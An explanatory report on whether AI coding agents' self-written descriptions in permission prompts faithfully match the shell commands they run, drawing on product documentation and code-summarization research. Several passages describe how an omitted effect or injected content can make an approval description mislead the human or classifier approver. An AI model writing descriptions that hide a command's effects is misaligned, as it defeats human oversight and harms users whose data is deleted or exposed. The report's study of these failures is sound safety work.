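# How faithfully AI agents describe the commands they ask permission to run

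## What an agent shows when it asks permission to run a command

An AI agent is a language model with access to software tools, which let it act on a computer as well as write text. A coding agent, for example, takes a programmer's request in ordinary language, then reads files, edits them and runs commands in the shell, the text interface to the operating system. A single shell command can erase a directory or send a private file to another machine, so the makers of coding agents usually design them to ask for approval before running riskier commands.

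The approval prompt may show the command, a plain-language description of it, or both. In several products, the model that proposes the command also writes the description. An approver who is in a hurry or does not know the command may read only the description, and the reliability of the approval then depends on how accurately the description matches the command.

### From request to execution

Suppose a programmer has built a website on a laptop and asks the agent to put the new build on the web server. The model responds with a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. In simplified form it might look like this:

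```
tool:         shell
command:      rsync -a --delete build/ web01:/srv/site/
description:  Copy the built site to the server
```

In this command, the program `rsync` copies files from `build/` on the laptop to `/srv/site/` on a machine named web01. The `--delete` option also removes anything in the destination that isn't in the source. If the live site stores visitors' photographs in `/srv/site/uploads/` and the laptop has no such folder, the command deletes the photographs, even though every word of the description is true.

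A tool call is text that does nothing until other software acts on it. That software is the *harness*, the ordinary program around the model that receives tool calls, shows approval prompts and executes whatever the *approver* (a person or an automated model) accepts. While the call waits, it is a *pending action*. The harness first applies its rules. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, says that the harness enforces these rules, so instructions to the model affect what it attempts but not what Claude Code allows. In Manual mode, Claude Code runs a built-in set of read-only commands such as `ls` and `cat` without a prompt, and asks about other shell commands unless a rule allows them. In the Auto preset, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, asks before running any command that needs network access, such as copying files to web01.

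OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, the documentation of the interface through which editors connect to Codex, gives the clearest account of the steps that follow. The server first sends the editor an item containing the pending command and the directory it will run in. It then sends an approval request, which may include a `reason`, the command, or both. The editor returns a decision (accept, accept for the session, decline or cancel), the server confirms that the request is closed, and a final message gives the outcome as completed, failed or declined. No step compares the reason with the command.

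When the user accepts a command, the harness passes it to the shell. According to Google's *Shell tool (`run_shell_command`)*, Gemini CLI runs the command with `bash -c` on any system other than Windows and returns the output and exit code to the model. The description has no effect on what the command does.

### Where the prose comes from, and who sees it

The sentence in the permission prompt is usually an *agent-written description*, which the model writes in a free-text field of the same call that contains the command. Products differ in what they name this field and what they require the model to put there.

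Claude Code shows the approver both the command and a description of it, and the model writes both. According to the unofficial reference *Bash Tool*, the Bash tool takes a `command` and a `description`. Anthropic's published sample prompt shows the description "Run the test suite" with the command `npm test`. The same prompt also offers the option not to ask again for `npm test *`, which the harness derives from the command.

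In Gemini CLI, the model must supply a command and may add a description. Google defines the description as text "shown to the user for confirmation", so the approver should see it whenever the model supplies one. In the walk-through in Google's *Execute shell commands*, the prompt shows only the command: `Allow command 'npm test'?` Many people can no longer use Gemini CLI. Lyalin and Mullen (2026), in *An important update*, announced that from 18 June 2026 it would stop serving free users and Google AI Pro and Ultra subscribers, whom Google is moving to a successor, Antigravity CLI. It still works with enterprise licences and paid API keys.

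Codex CLI shows the command and, if the model supplies one, a `justification`. The model's instructions ask for this to be one short sentence on why the command needs escalated permissions, so a model can answer truthfully ("the upload needs network access") without mentioning that the command also deletes something. A change to the Codex source, *feat(tui): render structured network approval prompts in approval overlay*, shows how the harness assembles the prompt. The title is usually "Would you like to run the following command?", and the underlying request contains the command and an optional reason. When the harness has identified a network request, the title instead names the host, as in "Do you want to approve access to "example.com"?" The harness takes the host from the request itself, but the title doesn't describe what will happen there.

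Codex has not always shown the command beside the prose, and what an approver sees has depended on the client and its version. In *tui: fix approval dialog for large commands*, Rose reduced the dialog to the reason and the instructions and moved the command into the session history. Later, in *Chore: add cmd related info to exec approval request*, Rao (2026) reported that the approval panel in the VS Code extension and the app could appear empty because the new request format did not include the command. The fix added the command to the request.

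Microsoft's *Use tools with agents* covers Copilot, the assistant in the company's VS Code editor. It defines tool approval as deciding whether a specific call can run without the user's confirmation, so the call itself is what gets approved. It is unconfirmed whether Copilot's current prompt also includes an explanation written by the model.

The length allowed for the description also matters. In the open-source agent OpenCode, the prompt in the code that danielcherubini (2026) edited in a pull request calls for a "clear, concise description of what this command does in 5-10 words", and gives "Installs package dependencies" as a good answer for `npm install`. Both "Copy the built site to the server" (seven words) and "Mirror build/ to web01, deleting extra files there" (eight words) would fit, so the limit leaves room to mention the deletion but does little to discourage leaving it out.

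The approver can also be a model. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code starts in auto mode on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and a classifier decides most prompts in that mode. OpenAI offers a similar option for Codex, called auto-review, which it describes as changing the reviewer without granting new permissions. Misleading prose might sway a model as well as a person, and Codex's developers seem to have considered this. In *guardian initial feedback / tweaks*, Cunningham (2026) gave the automated reviewer the real sandbox and network reasons for retrying a command, but did not pass on the agent's justification as raw context for the retry.

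### Four descriptions of one command

An *effect* is a change or disclosure that running an action causes. *Fidelity* is the degree to which a description states the action's material effects and targets and states nothing false about them. Here is the rsync command with four possible descriptions:

| Description | Fidelity to the call |
|---|---|
| "Make /srv/site/ on web01 match build/, deleting files there that build/ lacks" | Faithful |
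| "Copy the built site to the server" | Omission: true, but leaves out the deletion |
| "Copy the built site to the test server, web02" | Wrong target: the call names web01 |
| "Copy new files to web01 and leave everything else there in place" | Contradiction: `--delete` removes files there |

A reader who sees both the command and the description can catch the wrong server by comparing two names. The contradiction is slightly harder to catch, but `--delete` next to "leave everything else there in place" should make most people stop. The omission is harder to notice because the description contains nothing false. Only a reader who already knows what `--delete` does can spot it, and that reader needs the description least.

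Whether a description is faithful depends on which effects count as "material". The same command also sets timestamps on the server and opens a network connection, and a description that listed everything would be too long to be useful. Deleting a site's files is clearly material, but overwriting old pages with new ones is more arguable, since a person who asks for a new build on the server presumably expects that. Anyone who measures fidelity has to decide such cases first, and two raters may well decide them differently.

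A person or a program can check the description against the call because both appear in the same request. The call's effect depends on conditions outside the request, so rewording the description to match the call more closely does not reveal it. The `--delete` flag removes nothing if `/srv/site/` is empty, but the identical command wipes the whole site if the build failed and left `build/` empty. The name web01 may also point to a different machine from the one the programmer has in mind. The faithful description in the table matches the call in all these situations but does not tell the approver which of them holds. For some commands, nobody can establish the effects before they run.

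A description's fidelity is also separate from the command's safety. "Send the private login key in ~/.ssh to an outside server" may accurately describe a command that no one should approve, and a description may name the wrong server for a copy that would have harmed neither machine. Fidelity differs from comprehension too. Showing only the command rules out a false description, but a programmer who has never used `rsync` can read the command without realizing that files are at risk. A prose description may help that programmer understand the command, but it isn't guaranteed to be accurate.

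An agent's description of a command can be unfaithful for two reasons. The model may make a mistake, such as overlooking an option, shortening the description too much, or describing the command it intended instead of the slightly different one it wrote. The agent may also read *injected content*, meaning instructions hidden in material such as a web page or a project file, which can alter both the description and the command. An approver cannot tell from the text which cause is responsible. The two probably produce different patterns of failure, because mistakes occur where the model is weak, while an attacker can choose to omit the one effect that the approver would have refused.

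The Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting editors to coding agents, has a rule that covers both causes. When a client such as an editor runs the commands itself, it is responsible for checking them, even if the agent has already asked the user for permission. It should apply its policy to the full command, including the arguments and environment variables.

### Why approvers want a sentence at all

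Some users want a plain-language explanation of the command, though these problems might lead a designer to show only the command itself. Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. In the forum post *Make Reason Messages Human-Readable in Terminal Command Confirmations*, a user called king liked that Cursor now gave a reason before running a terminal command but disliked the reason itself: "Not in allowlist: top -c -b -n 1, head -50". The user wanted "Checking server load as you requested", or, for the command `php artisan migrate`, "Migrating database tables into MySQL", and argued that one sentence from the AI would let people understand the intent without parsing the command. Cursor's staff replied that the message explained why Cursor was asking permission, and that the top of the box already gave the reason for running the command, "Check server load with top -c".

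The message that king disliked looks like a *derived description*, text that fixed code computes from the tool call without using the agent's own account. It was accurate, but it meant nothing to this user. The proposed replacement reads far better, but "as you requested" is a claim that the action fits what the user wanted, which is a judgment the approver is supposed to make, not a fact about the command.

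*User authorized actions* (2025, revised September 2026), part of Amazon Web Services' Cloudscape Design System, recommends that the dialog show both the command, so that the user can verify what will run, and a description, for users who may not recognise the tool's name. A command of under about 40 characters goes in the dialog's title. A longer one, such as the 41-character rsync command, appears in full in a code block under the title "Allow this command?" The dialog should also make clear before approval whether the user can reverse the change, which "Copy the built site to the server" does not do. The original version of August 2025 did not tell designers to show the command. It called for a clear description of the change, its potential consequences and a list of the affected resources with their unique identifiers.

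One of the revised guidance's own examples shows how easily a description can include claims that the command doesn't support. The sample description for `npm test` includes the assurance "No files are modified and nothing is published." But `npm test` runs whatever script the project defines under the name "test", and such a script can write files or publish a package. The assurance may be true of a given project, but nobody can tell from the command alone.

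The guidance doesn't specify who writes the description, and it need not be the model. Raycast is a desktop launcher whose extensions can offer tools to an AI, and Raycast's *Tool* lets the maker of a tool supply a confirmation function. This function runs before the tool, receives the same input and returns a description of what the tool is about to do. Whether the description mentions the deletion then depends on the programmer who wrote the function rather than on the model.

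## Errors in machine-written summaries of code

An agent's description of a shell command is a very short summary of code. Researchers have manually checked longer summaries, which describe whole functions and classes. Their results show what kinds of mistakes a model makes when nobody is trying to deceive it, but are weaker evidence of how often the latest models make those mistakes.

### How a model turns code into a sentence

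A language model reads code and writes its summary as a sequence of tokens (words, symbols and fragments of words). It chooses each token of the summary by estimating what is likely to come next, given the code and what it has already written. This process doesn't run the code or check the finished summary against it. Older systems learned the task from functions paired with programmers' comments. According to *Semantic Similarity Metrics for Evaluating Source Code Summarization* (2022), most techniques at the time trained models to mimic the summaries in large code repositories. General-purpose models now summarize code from an instruction in plain English.

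Consider this short Python function:

```python
def archive_logs(folder):
    for f in folder.glob("*.log"):
        f.unlink()
```

`unlink` deletes a file, so the function deletes every log file in the folder. The name `archive_logs` doesn't affect what the function does, but it strongly suggests a purpose, and in most code such hints are correct. A model that relies on the name may therefore write "Archives the log files in a folder" instead of "Deletes every log file in a folder", which is the summary the instructions support.

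### What counts as an error

Researchers usually call false or unsupported statements in a summary hallucinations, and distinguish two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as "Archives the log files" does here. An extrinsic one adds something that may be true but can't be confirmed from the source, such as the backup in "Deletes the log files, which are already backed up".

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), which covers prose summaries by models from 2024, added labels for less clear-cut cases. An addition is "benign" if common knowledge or reasoning supports it and a reader would accept it, and a case is "questionable" if people may disagree about it. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, annotators scored 0.748 for clearly consistent and clearly unwanted summaries. Agreement fell to 0.58 when the comparison covered all the summaries and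 treated "questionable" as a separate class. Most of these annotators were specialists in hallucination, so similar disputes are likely when people rate agents' descriptions.

A summary that leaves something out, such as "Goes through the log files in a folder", is not a hallucination in either sense, so most of the research below doesn't count the omission as an error. *ETF* (Maharaj, Munigala and colleagues, 2024) and *ReFEree* (Bae, Na and colleagues, 2026) did not assess completeness. Bae, Na and colleagues argue that a false summary can mislead a developer however complete it is. That reasoning suits documentation better than approval prompts.

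### Why word overlap is a poor test

For years the standard way to grade a code summary was to compare its wording with a summary written by a person. The most common score, BLEU, counts the runs of one, two, three and four words that the two texts share. *Abstract Syntax Tree for Programming Language Understanding and Representation* (2023) gives the general formula. With equal weights it becomes:

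BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the generated summary that also appear in the reference, p₂ is the share of two-word runs, and so on. BP, the brevity penalty, equals 1 if the generated summary is at least as long as the reference and is less than 1 if it is shorter.

Suppose a script copies a website to a server and then deletes a temporary cache, and the reference reads "Deletes cache.db after copying the new build to the web server". Ignoring capitals and treating each filename as one word, four possible summaries score as follows:

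| Generated summary | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the new build to the web server then deletes cache.db | 9/11 | 7/10 | 5/9 | 4/8 | 0.63 |
| Copies the new build to the web server then deletes users.db | 8/11 | 6/10 | 5/9 | 4/8 | 0.59 |
| Copies the new build to the web server | 7/8 | 6/7 | 5/6 | 4/5 | 0.58 |
| Puts the latest build on the web server then erases cache.db | 6/11 | 2/10 | 1/9 | 0/8 | 0 |

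For the first summary, the four fractions multiply to about 0.159, whose fourth root is 0.63. Naming the wrong file costs one matching word and one matching pair, so the score drops by only 0.04, although one file is disposable and the other may hold every user's account. The third summary omits the deletion and, after a brevity penalty of 0.69, scores almost the same as the second. The last summary is accurate but shares no four-word run with the reference, so the basic formula gives it zero. (Many implementations adjust the formula to give a small positive number instead.)

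*Out of the BLEU* (2022) cites a study by Roy and colleagues, which found that on every metric examined, a gap of less than two points between code summarization systems did not reliably indicate a difference that people would see. *Evaluating Code Summarization Techniques* (2023) reports that some metrics became reliable for larger gaps, but BLEU did not.

Bae and colleagues tested the scores specifically against factual accuracy, using summaries of 1,825 Python functions and 230 Java functions. Language models proposed an accuracy rating for each summary, and three people corrected the ratings. The correlation between BLEU and the final ratings was 0.017 for Python and 0.068 for Java, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When a language model judged the summaries with the code in view, its ratings had correlations of 0.396 and 0.355. ChatGPT had written the summaries under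 instructions to include at least one false sentence in each, so few if any were fully accurate. BLEU might do somewhat better on a more ordinary mixture of accurate and inaccurate summaries.

There is some evidence that a low BLEU score, which means that a text shares little wording with a correct description, is a sign of hallucination. *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation* (Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam, 2025) examined code review comments and commit messages, the short notes that record what a change to a program does. Its figures imply that a faulty commit message would score lower than a sound one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For review comments the figure is only about 56%, and there the model with the best BLEU score also produced the most hallucinations. BLEU would be of little use to someone approving an agent's command, because it requires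 a correct description, and an approver who had one wouldn't need the agent's.

### Tracing a summary back to the code

A more direct method checks each thing the summary mentions against the code. The Entity Tracing Framework of Maharaj and colleagues was an early example for Java. A parser (a program that breaks code into its grammatical parts) lists the classes, methods and variables in the code, and a language model lists the code entities that the summary mentions. The framework then compares the two lists by string matching. An entity that appears only in the summary was probably invented. For each entity in both lists, the framework collects the sentences about it and asks a language model whether they describe it correctly.

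The authors' clearest example is a method called `getJobID`, which accepts a job name and always returns -1. The model Granite-20B described it as connecting to a database and looking up the job's ID, but the code doesn't use a database. The authors attribute the invention to the method's name.

To measure how often such errors occur without prompting, Maharaj and colleagues had experts check 411 summaries of unaltered open-source code. The summaries came from seven models in the Granite, Llama 3, CodeLlama and Mistral families, all now old and some small. The experts found at least one wrongly described entity in 130 summaries (31.6%), but marked only 303 of the 9,933 individual entity descriptions incorrect (about 3%). The rate per summary is higher because each summary described about 24 entities on average, and so had many chances to go wrong. A five-word description of a command has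 far fewer chances to include a false statement, but its brevity may make omissions more likely.

Tracing also helped models find errors. When GPT-4o received only the code and the whole summary, it scored 0.28 on F1, a measure that balances missed errors against false alarms and has a maximum of 1. With the framework, it scored 0.73. In the early rounds, the experts needed an average of half an hour or more per summary, often because they had to consult documentation online. People spend much less time than that on an approval prompt.

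The method can't catch omissions because it checks only what the summary mentions. The summary "Goes through the log files in a folder" passes because the files and the folder are real and accurately described. A check for omissions would have to list the code's effects and look for each one in the summary.

Bae and colleagues extended the checking by also retrieving the definitions of other functions that the code uses, since summaries often describe those too. To decide what to look for, they first examined 300 summaries of 100 real functions, written by Qwen-Coder, CodeLlama and GPT-4, and sorted the errors by type. Of these errors, 35% were misdescriptions of what the code does, often because the model had misread a function defined elsewhere. Another 33% were irrelevant or unverifiable additions, 15% were wrong types (a list where the code returns text, for example) and 14% were wrong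 names. These are shares of the errors, so they don't show how many summaries contained one. The researchers planted errors in their main benchmark because, they said, naturally written summaries contained too few for a rigorous test.

### Misleading names and comments

The `getJobID` case suggests that a model may rely on a name instead of the code. One example can't establish that, but an experiment can test it by changing the names without changing what the code does. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) replaced the meaningful names in Python programs and asked four models to summarise both versions. GPT-4o graded each summary against a reference, on a scale converted to 0–100. Some of the programs were classes written for practical use, and the others were solutions to programming competition problems.

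| Model | Ordinary classes, original names | Ordinary classes, names removed | Competition code, original names | Competition code, names removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 58.7 | 73.4 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 | 72.1 | 87.7 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 | 76.7 | 83.6 | 78.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 | 66.4 | 77.5 | 78.2 |

Without the names, every model lost at least 11 points on ordinary classes, and GPT-4o lost almost 29. In one case, GPT-4o recognised a Minesweeper game from the original code, but when the names were removed it described updates to a grid, line by line, and never identified the game.

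On the competition code, by contrast, removing names lowered scores by at most 5.6 points, and Llama 4 Maverick improved slightly. Le and colleagues' explanation is that variable names in this code are typically about two characters long, compared with about eight in the ordinary classes, so removing them takes away less information, and that the structure of a standard algorithm is often enough to identify it. The models evidently can read control flow (the order in which a program's instructions run), but they seem to rely on names when the names are informative and the structure is not.

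A lower score in this experiment doesn't necessarily mean a less faithful summary, because the graders were looking for the program's purpose. If `archive_logs` were renamed `method1`, a model might write "Loops over the log files in a folder and deletes each one". That summary omits whatever the programmer meant by archiving, but it would be more useful to an approver than one based on the original name.

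False names bear more directly on the concern about approvals. Le and colleagues tested them too, for instance by giving a function that adds numbers the name `compute_max`, but they asked the models to predict the program's output instead of summarizing the code. On 37 complex classes, GPT-4o's success rate at the first attempt fell from 76.6% to 71.1% and Qwen3-Coder's from 92.6% to 83.7%, while those of DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick hardly changed. In six of the eight comparisons, across both kinds of code, accuracy was lower with meaningless strings that look alike than with false names, the opposite of what we would expect if models simply believed names. Part of the loss from renaming may therefore come from the difficulty of telling variables apart rather than from missing or false meaning.

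Familiar names may also prompt a model to recall code it has seen before. When Le and colleagues changed the inputs to the competition programs, GPT-4o still gave the published output in 13 cases with the original names, but in only two with misleading names.

Two papers from 2026 found that names can mislead models about what code does. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* found that misleading names led models to make more high-confidence errors, and traced these errors to the renamed items rather than to a failure to follow the program's structure. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* found that renaming could change a model's conclusions about code whose behaviour had not changed. The paper treats names as useful evidence that is sometimes wrong, and doesn't claim to have identified the cause inside the model.

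Comments present a similar problem because they are written in ordinary language and the computer ignores them. In an example from Maharaj and colleagues, Llama 3 70B described a function's input as a list of "name=value" pairs. That format appeared only in an old line of code that a programmer had turned into a comment, and the working code expected something else. *CodeCrash* (2025) tested how well models reason about code by inserting plausible but false comments beside loops, assignments and return statements. An attacker could do the same, so the system in *TRUSTDESC* (2026) deletes all comments before a model describes a software tool from its code.

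These experiments show that names and comments influence what a model concludes, but not that a false name usually overrides a plain instruction such as `unlink`. The risk is probably greatest when the model can't see the instruction. Maharaj and colleagues observed that when code calls a function defined elsewhere, the model has little evidence of what the function does except its name, and their human annotators found those cases ambiguous too. An agent has the same problem with a command such as `npm test` unless it has already read the script that the command runs.

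### Summaries of code changes

A shell command usually changes something, so a summary of a code change may be a closer comparison to a description of a command than a summary of a finished function is. Liu and colleagues trained three models to write commit messages and code review comments, and two annotators classified 1,596 of the results. Depending on the model, 14.2% to 21.6% of the commit messages and 42.8% to 47.0% of the review comments contained a hallucination.

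The higher figures include accurate descriptions as well as false ones. A review comment should point out a problem, so the annotators counted a comment that merely described the change as a hallucination, even if it was accurate. For Llama 3.1, such departures from the task accounted for 17.4 of its 46.2 percentage points. Comments that conflicted with the code, a more serious error, made up 23.9 points. *HalluJudge* (2026) gives a typical example of such a conflict: a change altered only whether a program waits for a service to reply, but the model's comment warned of a database security flaw.

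The commit-message task is closer to what an agent does when it asks for approval, and most of the errors there contradicted the code. One generated message described a fix for "protocol version 3" when the new code applied only to versions below 3. The annotators also left between 5.6% and 16.4% of the commit messages undecided, often because the message mentioned something outside the visible change, so the true error rates could be somewhat higher.

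The models in this study were small, the largest having about 8 billion parameters, and Liu and colleagues left out commercial models because of the cost. *When Names Disappear* tested much larger models, which all scored between 86 and 88 on ordinary classes that kept their original names, but a quality score can't be converted into an error rate. None of these figures should be read as the error rate of a model in a current coding agent. There is also less research on this question than on faulty code. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) included code generation and code completion among its search terms, but not code summarisation.

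### Which errors would matter to an approver

Studies of code summaries generally count every false statement, including many that wouldn't affect a decision about whether to run the code. Bae and colleagues discuss a function that converts a web address and returns it as text. The summary said that the function returned a list of the address's parts. That error would matter to a programmer who relied on it, but it wouldn't change what the function does to anyone's files. The summary also said that the function was useful in web crawlers, a claim that nothing in the code supports but that an approver could ignore.

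An unsupported statement becomes serious when it reassures the reader. "Already backed up" and "useful in web crawlers" fall into the same category in these studies, but only the first could persuade someone to approve a deletion. The version error in the commit message would also matter if the sentence described a pending action, because it misstates which systems the change affects.

Wrong names should also count as more serious errors in permission requests than in code summaries. Bae and colleagues found that wrong names affected people's judgments of a summary's accuracy less than wrong types or wrong functionality did. That makes sense for documentation, where a programmer can usually work out which variable the author meant. But in a request to delete a file, the name identifies the target, so a description that says `cache.db` when the command deletes `users.db` has failed even if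 the rest is correct.

Omission is potentially the most harmful error for an approver, but these studies barely measure it. The closest figure comes from Liu and colleagues, whose annotators judged 7% to 16% of commit messages too generic to be informative and did not count them as hallucinations. Even that category would probably not include "Copy the built site to the server", which is specific and accurate but does not mention the deleted photographs.

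## Language models that explain shell commands

Some research deals with shell commands directly, and part of it counts omissions as errors. The two systems with the most detailed tests are Raconteur, from 2024, and Bash-Commenter, from July 2026. Both are general-purpose language models that were trained further on commands paired with explanations. They have 6 and 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

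### Why commands are harder to explain than most code

A single letter often determines what a shell command does. `grep error log.txt` prints the lines that contain "error", and `grep -v error log.txt` prints all the others. Each program interprets its own options, so the same letter can mean different things. In `rsync`, `-n` requests a trial run that changes nothing. In `sort`, it sorts by numerical value, and in `git commit`, it skips checks that a project normally runs before recording a change.

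*NL2Bash* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2018) explains why ordinary code analysis helps less with shell commands. The grammar of Bash, the most widely used shell, covers the overall structure of a line, such as how commands are joined, but each program defines its own options. Quotation marks can also change what a command does. If the variable `VAR` contains the text `old logs`, then `rm -rf "$VAR"` deletes one folder called "old logs", but `rm -rf $VAR` deletes two, "old" and "logs".

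One line can also contain several languages. In `awk 'BEGIN { system("rm notes.txt") }'`, the shell starts `awk` and passes it a program written in awk's own language. That program contains a second shell command, which deletes the file `notes.txt`.

Lin and colleagues collected 9,305 pairs of commands and descriptions, excluding commands with embedded programs or redirection, such as the `>` that sends output to a file and can overwrite its contents. The descriptions of these simpler commands still averaged 11.7 words, slightly more than the 5 to 10 words that OpenCode's prompt allows.

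### Raconteur, an explainer for security analysts

*RACONTEUR* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a system for analysts who review commands that security software has flagged as suspicious. The model that explains a command therefore didn't write it; a person or another model did, so the explanation isn't an agent-written description. It isn't a derived description either, because a language model writes it.

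Two of their examples show the difficulty analysts face. Both commands open a network connection in almost the same way, so "Opens a connection to a remote server" would be true of both. One checks whether a server is working by looking for "ok" in its reply. The other connects a shell to the remote machine, so that whoever controls that machine can run commands on the local one.

The dataset contains 254,000 samples, 90% of which were used for training. The malicious commands came from two libraries of attack tests and a tool that generates remote-control commands of the kind just described. The harmless ones came from NL2Bash and a large code collection. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the explanations from prompts that included documentation and the libraries' notes on each command. Four computer science researchers then inspected and corrected 200 of the test samples.

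On those 200, Raconteur scored 53.6 out of 100 on BLEU, the word-overlap measure, compared with 48.8 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 38.8 for GPT-4. GPT-3.5-Turbo probably beat the stronger GPT-4 because it had written the first drafts of the reference answers. When Deng and colleagues asked 52 computer science students to rate explanations, GPT-3.5-Turbo did relatively poorly because its answers tended to be short. The students rated Raconteur's explanations the most correct for malicious commands and second to GPT-4's for harmless ones.

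In a more useful test, GPT-3.5-Turbo read the explanations and judged whether each command was malicious. It caught 79.2% of the malicious commands with Raconteur's explanations, compared with 59.8% with GPT-4's and 47.1% with those from Raconteur's base model. The fifth that it missed with Raconteur's explanations would be *silent passes*, harmful actions that an analyser clears as harmless, so that no warning appears. The researchers did not report how well GPT-3.5-Turbo did with the command alone, so it is unclear how much the explanations helped. They also had students rate how much an explanation helped them judge a command, but did not report whether the students' judgments were right.

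Raconteur also labels commands with entries from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' goals ("tactics") and the means they use ("techniques"). Deng and colleagues give the example of a Windows command that runs a function called `KRShowKeyMgr`. A literal description is accurate but omits that the function is a way of exporting stored login credentials, which the label "Credential Access" makes clear.

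To choose a label, the system converts its explanation into a vector (a list of numbers that represents the meaning) and finds the technique whose official description has the most similar vector. The top choice had the right technique for 52.4% of test commands and the right tactic for 75.0%, compared with 26.0% and 55.5% for GPT-4. Because the system matches the explanation rather than the command, an effect missing from the explanation can't influence the label. The published formula always returns the nearest technique, even for a harmless command, so a label on its own is not evidence of an attack.

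### Looking up the manual

A model's training data may not cover the options of a company's internal tool, so Raconteur searches the available documentation and adds relevant passages to the model's prompt. To train the search, Deng and colleagues split the manual pages of 1,662 programs into snippets and generated random commands from the programs and options listed there, so they knew which snippets belonged to which command. In tests, the search ranked a matching snippet above a non-matching one about 98% of the time.

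A model may not follow the documentation even when it has the right passage. If a company's internal tool has the same name as a public one, for example, the model may explain the public tool from memory. Deng and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing program names with random strings in both the commands and the documentation during training, so that the model could rely only on the text it was given.

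There is little evidence that adding documentation improves explanations. In the closest comparison, it raised Raconteur's BLEU score only from 56.2 to 56.8. However, the commands came from public libraries, so their options may already have been in the model's training data, and the researchers gave no separate result for private tools.

Errors can also arise earlier, when options are extracted from the documentation. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes a checker that lists the valid options of 482 programs from their help text and manual pages, then uses this list to reject invalid commands before an agent runs them. The checker caught 95.8% of the invalid commands but also rejected 10.0% of the valid ones. Every wrongly rejected command involved a real option that the extraction had missed. An explainer that relied on the same list would have left those options unexplained or guessed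 at their meaning.

*The Command Line GUIde* (2025) has a language model read a program's manual page in advance and write a grammar of its options. Ordinary software then displays the options as a form, which changes as the user edits the command. A person could check the grammar once and reuse it, but would have to check each new explanation a model writes.

### Training a model on near misses

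In *Bash-Commenter*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) focused on the small differences that change what a command does. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a large collection of shell scripts and related text, then on 16,623 commands and scripts with descriptions. In the last stage, which they call syntax-aware preference optimization, they used 2,034 pairs of descriptions, each with one right and one slightly wrong.

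Each training pair consists of a correct description of a command and a correct description of an altered version of that command. To produce the altered version, a program parses the original into a syntax tree, changes one item in the tree, for instance by deleting an option or replacing `head` with `tail`, and turns the result back into a command. DeepSeek-V3 wrote most of the descriptions, and another model, DeepSeek-R1, checked the pairs. Bash-Commenter receives only the original command and learns to prefer the description that fits it.

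The rsync command that deletes the photographs shows why this could help with approvals. Removing `--delete` produces `rsync -a build/ web01:/srv/site/`, which "Copy the built site to the server" describes well. In training, that sentence would become the rejected description of the original command. Yu and colleagues had reason to focus on options, because a missing option was the most common error type they identified in 856 Stack Overflow posts about Bash errors, at 28.7%.

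For a command x, a correct description c and a rejected description r, the training minimises:

loss = −log σ(Δ), where Δ = β × [log(p(c|x) / p₀(c|x)) − log(p(r|x) / p₀(r|x))]

Here p is the probability the model now assigns to a description, p₀ is the probability it assigned before this stage, β sets how strongly the training reacts to changes, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start, p equals p₀, so Δ is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If the model becomes twice as likely to write the correct description and half as likely to write the rejected one, then with β = 1 the loss falls to 0.22. The loss measures a relative preference, so a low value doesn't mean that the correct description has become likely.

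Without this stage, the BLEU score fell from 33.4 to 23.0 for single commands and from 22.2 to 20.7 for scripts. Yu and colleagues didn't have people rate the version without it, so it is unclear how many omissions the method prevents.

### How people rated the comments

Twenty-four people with more than five years of Bash experience rated descriptions of 200 single commands and 100 scripts. They worked in pairs, without knowing which system had written each description, and gave scores from 1 to 4 for correctness and completeness. DeepSeek-R1 rated the descriptions separately. The table shows the percentage of descriptions that received a 3 or 4.

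| Description by | Rated by | Single commands: correct | Single commands: complete | Scripts: correct | Scripts: complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bash-Commenter | People | 79.5 | 82.0 | 73.0 | 71.0 |
| Bash-Commenter | DeepSeek-R1 | 76.5 | 80.0 | 70.0 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | People | – | – | 69.0 | 69.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | – | – | 66.0 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | People | – | – | 66.0 | 69.0 |
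| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | – | – | 63.0 | 66.0 |

The human ratings deserve more weight, since DeepSeek-R1 also helped select the training data. A description that scores 3 can still have faults. Only 54.5% of single-command descriptions and 31% of script descriptions got the top mark for correctness.

Bash-Commenter leads GPT-4.1 in correctness by four scripts out of 100, which is too few to establish that it is better. Neither GPT-4.1 nor Claude 3.7 Sonnet was rated on single commands, which are closer to what an approval prompt usually contains.

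### What the incorrect comments got wrong

Yu and colleagues also had two experts sort 100 of Bash-Commenter's incorrect descriptions by their main error. Half described single commands and half described scripts. The last column shows what an approver would miss with each type of error.

| Main error | Single commands | Scripts | What the approver would fail to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted option or parameter | 38% | 18% | That a setting changes the effect, such as `--delete` removing files during a copy |
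| Misinterpreted function | 24% | 28% | What the command is for; it may print the lines that the description says it filters out |
| Incomplete logic | 16% | 34% | That there is another step or condition, such as a restart after the copy |
| Overly general wording | 10% | 12% | Which files, machines or accounts the command affects |
| Invented function | 8% | 6% | That something the description promises, such as a backup, won't happen |
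| Language problems | 4% | 2% | Usually nothing, unless the wording hides the target |

Omitted options and incomplete logic together make up 54% of the errors for single commands and 52% for scripts. Misinterpreted and invented functions make up another 32% and 34%. A check for false statements alone would therefore miss many of the errors. The true share of omissions may be higher, because the experts examined only descriptions with low scores for correctness and could have missed some that were accurate but incomplete.

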